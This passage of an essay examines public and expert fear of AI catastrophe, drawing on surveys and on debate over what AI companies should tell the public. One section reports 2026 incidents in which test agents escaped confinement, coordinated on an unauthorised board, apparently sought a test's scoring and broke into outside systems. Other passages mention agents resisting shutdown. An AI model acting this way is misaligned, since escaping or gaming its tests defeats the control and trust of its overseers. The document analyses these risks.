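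If a disaster never comes, that won't prove that people worried too much. People are right to worry about a 5% chance of catastrophe, even though 19 times out of 20 it won't happen.

### What AI researchers expect

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because researchers disagree widely. Half of them answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%.

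Grace and her colleagues surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Alexander reports that over half put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, and that 72% wanted the field to prioritize safety research more. In 2023, between 38% and 51% had answered at least 10%, depending on the question's wording, so concern probably grew a little. But 68% of respondents in the 2023 survey also thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

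A 5% chance of something so bad is not small. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident is about 1%, and governments spend heavily to reduce it. But "disempowerment" includes futures in which nobody dies, so the 5% is not an estimate of anyone's chance of being killed.

Critics also doubt that the question measures much. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how it frames the subject. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking for forecasts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how unsure they are. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust her method is because of misunderstandings. But even a perfect survey would collect only opinions, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count.

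In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most, and 3,718 people answered in their own words. Malicious use came first at about 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than the 5% who named hype, and another 4% mentioned keeping AI aligned with human values or under control.

This is hard to reconcile with Grace's results, since someone who gives extinction a 10% chance might be expected to name it first. Perhaps some researchers give a percentage when asked but do not take it very seriously. Others may think the danger is real but distant. The two surveys also had different respondents, and only about 8% of those O'Donovan and colleagues invited took part.

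Severin Field's survey of 111 experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, helps explain the split. Field found that some experts regard AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while others expect advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The least worried experts knew the least about ideas from safety research. Ignorance may make people complacent, or it may be that only worried people read about safety. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. These shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements.

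More discussion does not seem to settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

### Whether the public is more afraid than the experts

Some of the public's answers are far more pessimistic than the researchers'. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. If they meant a chance above 50%, their estimates were at least ten times the median researcher's in 2023. But people may mean very different probabilities by "somewhat likely", and only 27% of voters called extinction likely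 in the June 2026 poll that Jain reported.

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) avoid that problem in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* by asking 400 American voters and 120 experts the same questions. Both groups rated the likelihood and impact of 18 dangers, from biased algorithms to the collapse of civilisation. Voters thought the dangers were more likely and more serious than the experts did, but the two groups ranked them in much the same way. Both considered existential dangers less likely than economic ones but more damaging. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they cannot tell whether voters are alarmist or experts complacent. Another reason for caution is that they emailed 8,000 experts to recruit the 120.

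The public seems less worried than experts about an AI disaster short of extinction. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked how likely it was that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median "superforecaster" (a person with an unusually good record of predictions) said 70%, and the public said 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

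The table sets this result beside two comparisons that O'Donovan and colleagues made between researchers worldwide in 2024 and the British public in 2023.

| Question | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of a major AI harm event by 2050 | 35% | 62% |
| Share who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 28% | 9% |
| Share who don't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives | 36% | below 1% |

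Researchers and the British public disagree most about AI's benefits, but both groups most often chose the same three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. If the researchers are right, though they have an interest in thinking well of their own work, many people's mistake is to expect too little good from AI. That supports Baker's concrete benefit messages more than it supports silence about danger.

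Developers' gravest warnings go well beyond the median expert's view. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. The institute's median expert gave a 5% chance by 2050 of a far smaller catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That estimate assumes AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, and it falls to 1% if progress is slow. People who adopted Hubinger's number would therefore be more afraid than most experts think they should be. But according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon wrote when he resigned that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears in the press to sound sensible.

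Experts may also have become more worried since these surveys. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced models. In 2024, the experts Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed wanted a faster pace than voters did.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

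In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause parts of its work on new models.

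Anthropic then disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did.

These events are good evidence that developers cannot yet reliably confine their agents, even in tests they design themselves. They do not show a path to extinction. For that, agents would also have to survive people's attempts to shut them down, acquire the means to kill on a vast scale, and have some reason to use them. Let e be the probability that agents escape control and r the probability that everything else follows if they do. Then

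chance of extinction by this route = e × r

A break-in is evidence about e. If r stays the same, someone who raises her estimate of e from 30% to 90% should triple her estimate of the danger. Someone who already put e at 80% can raise her estimate of the danger by a quarter at most, because e cannot exceed 100%. The break-ins should therefore have alarmed sceptics more than people already worried. The break-ins might also lower r, if developers and governments learn from them.

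Most of the disagreement is about r, and the people who issue warnings have said little about it. According to a BBC News report reproduced in The Overspill (2026), Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and did not spell out how future ones might wipe people out. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, went a little further. Axios reports that he described "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy computing power and spread across networks. Such agents would be hard to shut down, but his scenario includes no reason for them to kill anyone.

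Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually enough for people to make it safe, said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term. "Most people could die," he warned, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). His warning carries more weight than most because he changed his mind about the timing, though he was never an optimist. Alexander quotes his earlier estimate of a 50/50 chance of doom soon after human-level AI.

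### Andrew Sharp's case against the warnings

The writer Andrew Sharp thinks anxiety about AI is rational but calls the public conversation after Coxon's resignation "absurd and irresponsible". In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) complains that AI leaders amplify every piece of evidence for their fears and frighten millions of people who are too busy to follow the subject. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in did very limited damage and that the reporting was too dramatic.

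Sharp's best arguments concern the steps that would have to follow an escape. Making a biological weapon that kills billions would be extremely difficult. Launching nuclear missiles requires several people to act, and large banks keep backups with no connection to any network. A warning that ignores these obstacles is incomplete. But they are obstacles to attacks people have already thought of, and several depend on humans who might be deceived or bribed. Sharp's argument is weaker when he calls some of the worried experts "just crazy", because that does not show they are wrong.

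He also points to past false alarms, including OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 and Amodei's forecast of 20% unemployment. But OpenAI never expected GPT-2 to cause a catastrophe, and the period Amodei's forecast covers won't end for years. Even when a warning of a possible disaster is accurate, the disaster usually doesn't happen. If a forecaster correctly gives three unrelated disasters a 10% chance each, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that none of them will happen. It would take many more failed warnings to show that a forecaster who gives such odds is exaggerating.

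The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman draws the opposite conclusion from the record. In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), he argues that the worried experts have been right for a decade, while those who dismissed AI as hype have repeatedly been wrong. He is largely right about how quickly AI has improved. But someone can correctly predict that AI will become very powerful and still be wrong about what it will do with that power, just as Sharp expects self-improving AI soon but remains calm.

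At least one of the warnings Sharp quotes gives a timeframe, though he calls the leaders' fears "vague and unfalsifiable". On 12 September Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. By September 2027 researchers should be able to say whether any model came close to that capability.

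### Whether people fear the wrong danger

In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Semafor's technology editor Reed Albergotti (2026) argues that people who blindly believe warnings of extinction will miss real risks, such as the damage AI could do to the economy and society as it changes how people work and communicate.

The forecasts give him some support. Many Americans say the destruction of humanity is likely, but the public considers a smaller disaster less likely than experts do. People preparing for the end of the world might neglect smaller dangers, such as threats to the power grid.

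There is little sign that fear of losing control of AI has made people forget about work. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no good evidence of such a distraction, and polls suggest that people hold both worries at once. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and that about as many say so about protecting workers. One of them, a truck driver in Minnesota, could already picture self-driving trucks on his highway day and night.

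Albergotti could still be right about politicians and newspapers, which cannot attend to everything at once, but some work helps with both kinds of danger. For example, testing whether an agent stays within its instructions helps prevent both an expensive accident at a bank and a loss of control.

### The damage attributed to fear

In April 2026 a 20-year-old Texan allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Police found a manifesto that warned of human extinction and threatened murder, according to *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026). Shortly before, someone had fired 13 bullets into the house of an Indiana city councilman who supported a data centre, and left a sign opposing data centres at his door. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible"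 and that such ideas "do have consequences".

The manifesto makes it plausible that fear of extinction contributed to the attack on Altman's home. It does not show where the suspect got that fear, which could have come from Altman, campaigners or a film. The Indiana sign concerned data centres, which people oppose mostly for local reasons.

Fear is also a very poor predictor of violence. If a quarter of America's roughly 270 million adults think extinction is likely, that is almost 70 million people, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone. But if the warnings drove one listener in ten million to violence, someone could die, and no poll would detect the effect. A speaker can reasonably respond by condemning violence and avoiding vilifying individuals, but withholding an honest estimate of the danger would be a much larger step.

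The American government's restriction of two Anthropic models in June 2026 is a weaker example of harm from fear. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Fortune (2026) reported, and the company disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), so customers lost the models for up to 18 days.

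Nobody outside the government knows exactly why it acted. Just Security notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic said the concern was a reported "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It considered the jailbreak minor and common to other companies' models. Relations between the two sides were already bad. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) points out that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March.

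Anthropic's warnings may still have played a part. An official who had heard the company say in April that criminals might misuse Mythos would probably take a jailbreak more seriously. But that is a guess, and it concerns officials' beliefs rather than public fear. If the jailbreak was dangerous, the restriction was a sensible precaution.

The most widespread harm might be that people avoid tools that would help them. In the Yahoo News survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles takes this as a sign that people fear AI and use it anyway. But the figure excludes anyone too frightened to try a chatbot, so it cannot rule out that fear keeps some people away. YouGov found that frequent users worry more about extinction than people who never use AI, which is better evidence that this particular fear does not deter many people. More specific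 warnings can deter people, as when Zhou and colleagues' cards about health risks made people less willing to ask a chatbot medical questions. That harmed them only if the chatbot would have given better answers than the search engine they chose instead.

### What fear may have achieved

These costs should be weighed against the harm that fear may have prevented, with the same standard of proof for both. California passed SB 53, its AI safety law, after years of warnings, and developers now test their models for dangerous abilities before release. It would be surprising if concern about catastrophe had nothing to do with either. But that concern was strong among experts and inside the companies, so the law and the tests might have come about even if the public had been much calmer. OpenAI's pause came after an actual accident, the Hugging Face break-in.

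Most voters share a fear of AI, but it has had little effect at the federal level so far, and they do not yet have the policy they say they want. Axios describes the Trump administration as having largely resisted binding rules for AI, and in the AP-NORC poll 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling the subject.

A small reduction in a very large danger could still outweigh all the harms described here. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 2% chance, even if AI progresses slowly, of a catastrophe by 2100 that kills a tenth of humanity, or about 820 million people. If precautions inspired by fear cut that chance by a hundredth, from 2% to 1.98%, they would save 0.02 × 0.01 × 820 million, or about 164,000 lives on average. The hundredth is an invented figure, and fear could also raise the chance by as much and kill as many people, if frightened governments race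 to build powerful AI before their rivals or pass rules that stop researchers from finding flaws. The effect of fear therefore depends more on what people do in response than on how afraid they are.

It would also be hard to tell if the warnings had worked. Some of the institute's forecasters expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If that happens, people may conclude that the warnings were foolish because no catastrophe came. Similarly, little went wrong after programmers repaired the world's computers ahead of the year 2000, and people still argue about whether the repairs were necessary.

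The warnings of September 2026 gave most people nothing useful to do with their worry. Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune, complained that Coxon's post left the public anxious without saying what anyone was supposed to do. The employees who signed July's open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had at least made a request that a voter could put to a senator. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they wanted an international effort to develop ways to slow down together.

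## What companies should tell the public

Companies have to decide what to say before anyone has measured how much their past warnings frightened people. Baker, Amodei, Altman and others have made five proposals between them: say less about danger, describe benefits that people can picture, deliver benefits before advertising them, keep talking openly about danger, and make the company's conduct match its words. A company could follow several of these at once.

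Some arguments about what companies should tell the public are predictions about a message's effect, such as less opposition to data centres, and evidence can prove them wrong. Others are based on a duty to tell people the truth, even if the company loses trust or sales by doing so. Amodei used both kinds in one sentence at the end of his August post. Ma quotes him as writing that honesty "is the right thing on the merits", and that for public trust it is "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" ignoring the risks. An experiment could refute the second claim but not the first.

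### Saying less about danger

Baker wants fewer warnings because he thinks they feed opposition to data centres and so threaten America's lead in AI. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, adds that fear could make AI less safe. On the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026, he said that well-respected people had done a lot of damage with stories of doom, which scare people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. In June 2025 he had told journalists in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and that developers who want AI to be safe should build it in the open. Nvidia sells chips for data centres, so Huang has as clear an interest in the matter as Baker.

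In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng compares AI with nuclear power to explain how fear could do harm. He argues that oil companies spent years making people afraid of nuclear energy, that this fear held back reactor construction, and that millions of people died early from air pollution from other power sources. Too much fear of AI could lead to deaths in the same way, and hardly anyone would notice, because nobody can name the patients whom an undiscovered drug would have saved.

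All three men assume that the fear exceeds the danger, and that companies could reduce the fear by talking less. Ng is right that mistaken fear can lead to deaths. But people can call the fear of nuclear power exaggerated because researchers have decades of accident records, which they lack for advanced AI. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and the cost of building reactors also turned people against nuclear power, so the industry would still have had trouble if it had been quieter or more cheerful.

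Bad news can also undercut an optimistic message about AI. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Zuckerberg published an optimistic essay about AI on 10 August 2026, days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. Zuckerberg had not been forecasting doom, but the hack still made headlines.

Baker could reply that he wants a change of emphasis, and that an executive can report an accident in full without guessing at the odds of extinction. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, makes a similar but narrower complaint, that people have predicted "extreme things" that have not happened. Angelo supports him with a February 2026 study of 6,000 executives, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research. About two-thirds of them used AI, but the vast majority had seen little effect on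 their operations. Lehane also criticises optimists, and mocks the prediction that everyone will soon live by the beach and paint watercolours. His complaint is a good argument for dropping poorly supported forecasts, but not for withholding what a company has found in its own tests.

### Making the benefits concrete and personal

In an episode of David Senra's podcast released on 23 August 2026, Altman said that the people building AI had "not as a field done a very good job" of explaining its advantages or how to reduce its dangers, though they had talked for years about extinction and disappearing jobs. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026) reports that he also parodied the industry's usual pitch: "dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts".

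Most of Altman's argument is in the joke. If companies ask people to give up control over their own lives in exchange for cures and cheaper goods, many will refuse, however good the cures are. He would offer them "more power and personal freedom" and talk about what they could do with it, such as starting a small business. Lehane had said in April that OpenAI needed to explain why AI would be good for people and "for their families". Paul Argenti, a professor at Dartmouth College who studies corporate reputation, told Axios that the first company to understand the power of communication "is going to win". His model is Google's old advertisement with the father and daughter, in which the technology helps someone do something viewers already care about.

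Amodei has a personal story of this kind, though he told it while defending himself against people who call him a "doomer". His father died in 2006 of an illness that doctors could then cure about half the time. Three or four years later, they could cure roughly 95% of patients, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025). The story explains better than any promise to cure cancer why a few years' delay in medical research matters. It does not show that AI can shorten the delay, since the advance came long before today's models.

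This proposal assumes that people dislike AI partly because they don't know what it could do for them. The evidence for that is mixed. Most Americans in Annenberg's survey already expected AI to help medical research, but in Teneo's British experiment, practical promises persuaded people more than grand ones. Altman's own example, "the greatest boom in people starting smaller businesses that we have ever seen", is too grand by that standard. People will at least be able to check his prediction, because the US Census Bureau regularly publishes the number of applications to start a business.

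*The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg's essay for Meta, describes how his AI agent plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter and orders the ingredients. It also gives the example of teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, who received a $50,000 bonus this year because Meta's data centre there had increased tax revenue. The bonus is the better message because anyone can ask the school district whether it paid the money, and because it addresses people's doubts that a data centre will do anything for their town.

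A claim that people can check may still mislead them. 龙 reports that Baker likes to cite Loudoun County in Virginia, which he says has both the highest incomes and the most data centres in the country. But Loudoun is a suburb of Washington with many well-paid commuters, so it would probably be rich without the data centres. Richland Parish may not be typical either, because a company naturally chooses its best case. Meta could answer this objection by publishing the same figures for every place where it has built data centres, including changes in electricity bills and the number of permanent jobs.

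Even a representative list of benefits would not address the fear of a disaster. Platformer, a technology newsletter, called Zuckerberg's essay "facile" and "self-serving", and complained that people fixate on AI curing all disease but mostly ignore headlines about scientists using it to engineer new viruses. After Altman's interview, some commentators argued that the public had understood the industry's bargain and rejected it. Altman's position partly meets this objection, since he also wanted companies to explain how to reduce the dangers. He welcomed some of the public's mistrust, too. Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026) quotes him as calling scepticism of rapid change "probably a good feature of human society". His version of the proposal therefore leaves room for frank warnings, provided that companies explain the benefits and the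 precautions equally well.

### Delivering benefits before advertising them

Amodei doubts that better advertising would help much, and in the August post he dismissed the idea of "a glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin", Kahn reports. He would rather win back trust with a result, such as a cure for cancer. He said Anthropic was doing more work in biology and medicine and had seen "early glimmers" of success. Until it has accomplished something, he intends to avoid empty promises and talk honestly about the risks.

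This claim about effect has a sensible basis. A company can exaggerate what its product will do in ten years, but it would struggle to fake a cure for long because doctors would see that patients weren't recovering.

Curing cancer is a poor test of when companies should start talking about AI's benefits, though. Cancer is a large group of diseases, and a new drug commonly takes ten years or more from discovery to approval. A company that said nothing hopeful in the meantime would leave the public with only its warnings. It would also be withholding true information, since doctors already use AI to help find early cancers. Amodei could answer that he objects to empty promises, not to reports of finished results, however small. On that reading, he and Baker are closer than their argument suggests, because Baker also wants the stories companies tell about real people to be true.

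He may also expect too much from success. COVID-19 vaccines saved millions of lives, yet many people still distrust the companies that made them. A cure also wouldn't make an uncontrolled model less dangerous, so people could reasonably be grateful to a company for a drug and still want inspectors in its laboratories.

### Speaking openly of danger

Amodei was calling warnings a duty before he began arguing with Baker. In an interview published on 30 July 2025, he said that Anthropic has a "duty to warn the world about what's going to happen", according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). He said he felt obliged to warn about the risks because the future could be so good, presumably since people then have more to lose. He also thought there was a 20% or 25% chance that models would stop improving within two years, in which case his warnings would look silly and everyone would make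 fun of him. He said he was "totally fine with that", whereas someone who warned people only to gain credibility would mind a great deal.

American law recognises such duties in some relationships. A manufacturer must generally warn buyers of foreseeable dangers that are not obvious. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) concerned a student who told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens, even if this means breaking confidentiality.

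In both cases the person with the duty knows something that the people in danger don't, the harm is serious, and a warning would help them avoid it. This describes developers best when they report their own tests and accidents. If a model helps a novice with a dangerous pathogen or breaks out of a test environment, the company may be the only one who knows. An executive who estimates the chance of extinction may have seen the next model, but most of the reasoning is public and outsiders can judge it for themselves. So developers have a strong duty to disclose what they find and a weaker one to volunteer their guesses about the distant future. But if a senator asks an executive for his guess, he should give his real one.

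Whether people can use a warning also affects how much good it does. If p is the probability of a harm, H its size and f the share of it that people would avoid after hearing the warning, then the warning is worth giving, judged by its effects alone, when

p × f × H > c

where c is the cost of the warning, including needless worry. Suppose that criminals who imitate relatives' voices with AI target 2% of households a year and take $5,000 from each, and that advice to hang up and ring back would prevent half of the losses. The advice is then worth $50 a year to the average household (0.02 × 0.5 × $5,000), for a minute of its time. These figures are invented. With extinction, H is enormous, but a private citizen can do almost nothing to avoid it, so f is close to zero unless the warning changes what governments or companies do. A warning about extinction is therefore much more useful if it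 comes with a specific request to lawmakers.

Lawmakers and voters also need to know about the dangers to judge policy. A Californian who has heard only about AI's benefits cannot tell whether SB 53 is too strict, too weak or a waste of money. If companies kept quiet about the risks, the people who already know about them would make the decision, and many of those people work for the companies. Young people choosing a career can prepare for a shortage of entry-level office jobs only if someone tells them that one may be coming.

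But the forecast may be wrong, and then preparing for it does harm. A student who gave up accountancy after hearing Amodei's forecast in May 2025 would have been reacting to something that had not happened by the following spring. In March 2026, according to Angelo, American employers added 178,000 jobs and unemployment fell to 4.3%. Graduates could still be struggling despite those national figures, and the period the forecast covers has years left. The student still needed to know how confident Amodei was and what would change his mind. A company's duty to warn should include saying how uncertain the warning is.

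Critics also object that warnings can be advertisements. Fortune (2026) called Amodei's January essay on AI's risks "as much a novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy, without accusing him of insincerity. The essay repeatedly mentions the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's behaviour as a protection against several dangers, and the constitution also helps distinguish Claude from its competitors. Readers can allow for this by giving more weight to disclosures that make the company look bad. For example, Anthropic's report that its own models had broken into outside systems is more convincing than an essay that presents an Anthropic product as the remedy.

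Amodei also defends openness by saying that people "instinctively understand" that the risks are real. Even if they do, they need more than a vague sense of danger to know which risks to worry about. A company with test results can show them that a particular risk is greater or smaller than they thought. If its models don't help someone trying to make a weapon, for instance, the company can reassure the public, and people will believe it more readily if it has also reported bad results.

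His claim that honesty does no harm to public trust is less secure. Research on two-sided messages suggests that admitting a drawback can make a speaker more credible but people less willing to accept the product, and nobody has tested this with developers' most serious warnings. His argument from duty does not depend on the claim about trust, but it does not settle how often developers should speak or in what tone. A surgeon must tell a patient that an operation could kill him, but she need not repeat it at every visit. Much of what Baker asks for concerns emphasis, and a developer could do this without hiding anything that people need to know.

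### Matching words with conduct

In his essay, Zuckerberg challenged his competitors, writing that he did not understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future". He thinks the warnings are overdone, but safety campaigners ask much the same question because they think the companies should stop.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The center had also published the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023. The organisers pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not show that its models were safe. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatories, including safety researchers and people who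 want AI to develop faster.

The charge of hypocrisy is that a company that believes its product might kill everyone should not hurry to build it. If it hurries, either it doesn't believe its own warning, which gives the public reason for scepticism, or it is acting recklessly, which gives the public reason for alarm. Hypocrisy does not make a warning false, and a chain-smoking doctor who says that smoking causes cancer is correct. But AI companies, unlike the doctor, make the product they warn about, and someone who creates a hazard owes people more than a warning. American product law broadly follows this principle, since a warning label does not excuse a manufacturer who could reasonably have made the product safer.

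Amodei answered a detailed version of the charge in October. Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on behalf of the public, had listed nine things he found hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warnings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they included deals for $500 billion of computing power, the use of Claude to lead 26% of the company's AI development tasks, the weakened commitment to pause, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Calvin also cited a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that Claude's break-ins were best understood as resulting from a setup mistake. The company later retreated from that letter.

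Amodei replied that the computing deals and the use of Claude in development were ordinary business, that the company needed flexibility in its safety policy, and that it could have handled the letter and the bill better. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, delayed the release of Mythos, refused to sell to companies based in China, and given 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI safety closely, accepted that these decisions had cost the company a lot, but thought other considerations had compelled it to make several of them.

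Both lists reflect a disagreement about what would happen if Anthropic stopped. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for everyone else. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% with Anthropic in the race. Building AI is consistent with fearing it if the chance would rise to 12% without Anthropic, because less careful companies would lead, but not if it would fall to 8%, because rivals would feel less need to hurry. Nobody can measure this difference, and every developer can tell itself that it is the careful one. Amodei's strategy therefore deserves less trust than his test results, which outsiders can reproduce.

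At the end of November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, though it came less than two weeks after the critical statement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, since research continues in the meantime. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had paused parts of its training for two weeks, and Kahn reported in August that some of its largest training runs were still on hold.

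Such pauses are better evidence of sincerity than another essay, because they delay products the companies want to sell. They would be more convincing if the company had said in advance what would trigger them and an outsider could check that it complied. That was the appeal of the promise Anthropic dropped in February. A company that cannot keep such a promise while its rivals continue development could still tell the public exactly which conditions would make it stop, and ask for a law that binds every company.

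### One announcement written three ways

Suppose a developer has built a model called Lantern that finds security flaws in software. The company, the model and all the figures are invented. It could announce only the benefit:

> In a trial at 40 hospitals, Lantern found 310 serious security flaws in a month. Staff had found 45 the month before. Lantern will help keep your medical records safe.

It could announce only the danger:

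> Lantern can break into computer networks without human help. Models like it could soon let criminals shut down hospitals and power stations, and society is not ready.

Or it could announce both:

> In a trial at 40 hospitals, Lantern found 310 serious security flaws in a month, compared with 45 found by staff the month before. Criminals could use the same skill to attack. In our tests, Lantern broke into 3 of 20 practice networks, while our previous model broke into none. With so few tests, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 38%, and real networks may be easier or harder. For 90 days we will supply Lantern only to hospitals and power companies. An outside laboratory will repeat the tests on 200 networks and publish the results. If Lantern breaks into more than half of them, we will not release it more widely. We recommend installing security updates promptly, because criminals may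 soon have similar tools.

A reader of the first version learns roughly how useful Lantern is, from figures a journalist could check with the hospitals. But this version doesn't mention that criminals could use the tool too. If they attack a hospital with it six months later, the reader will probably conclude that the company hid the danger.

She learns from the second version that something bad might happen, but not how likely it is, what the company has seen, or why anyone would build such a thing. She can't tell whether the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts or every time. She might support a ban, which could be the right policy, but she wouldn't know that hospitals would lose a tool that found seven times as many flaws as their staff did.

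The third version gives her enough information to work out that Lantern may be no better at breaking in than the model before it, which the company did not spell out. If the two were equally capable and three of the 40 tests succeeded, Lantern would have all three successes by chance about 12% of the time. Because the company has committed itself to a number, she can also tell a senator if she thinks a limit of half the networks is far too high. In three months she can check the laboratory's results to see whether the company kept its word.

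The third version has drawbacks. It is much longer than the others, and it will worry some readers more than reading only about the hospitals would. A broadcaster could also quote only the break-ins. The company could make this harder by putting the essentials in one sentence: "Lantern finds seven times as many flaws as hospital staff, but it also broke into 3 of 20 test networks, so for now only hospitals and power companies can use it."
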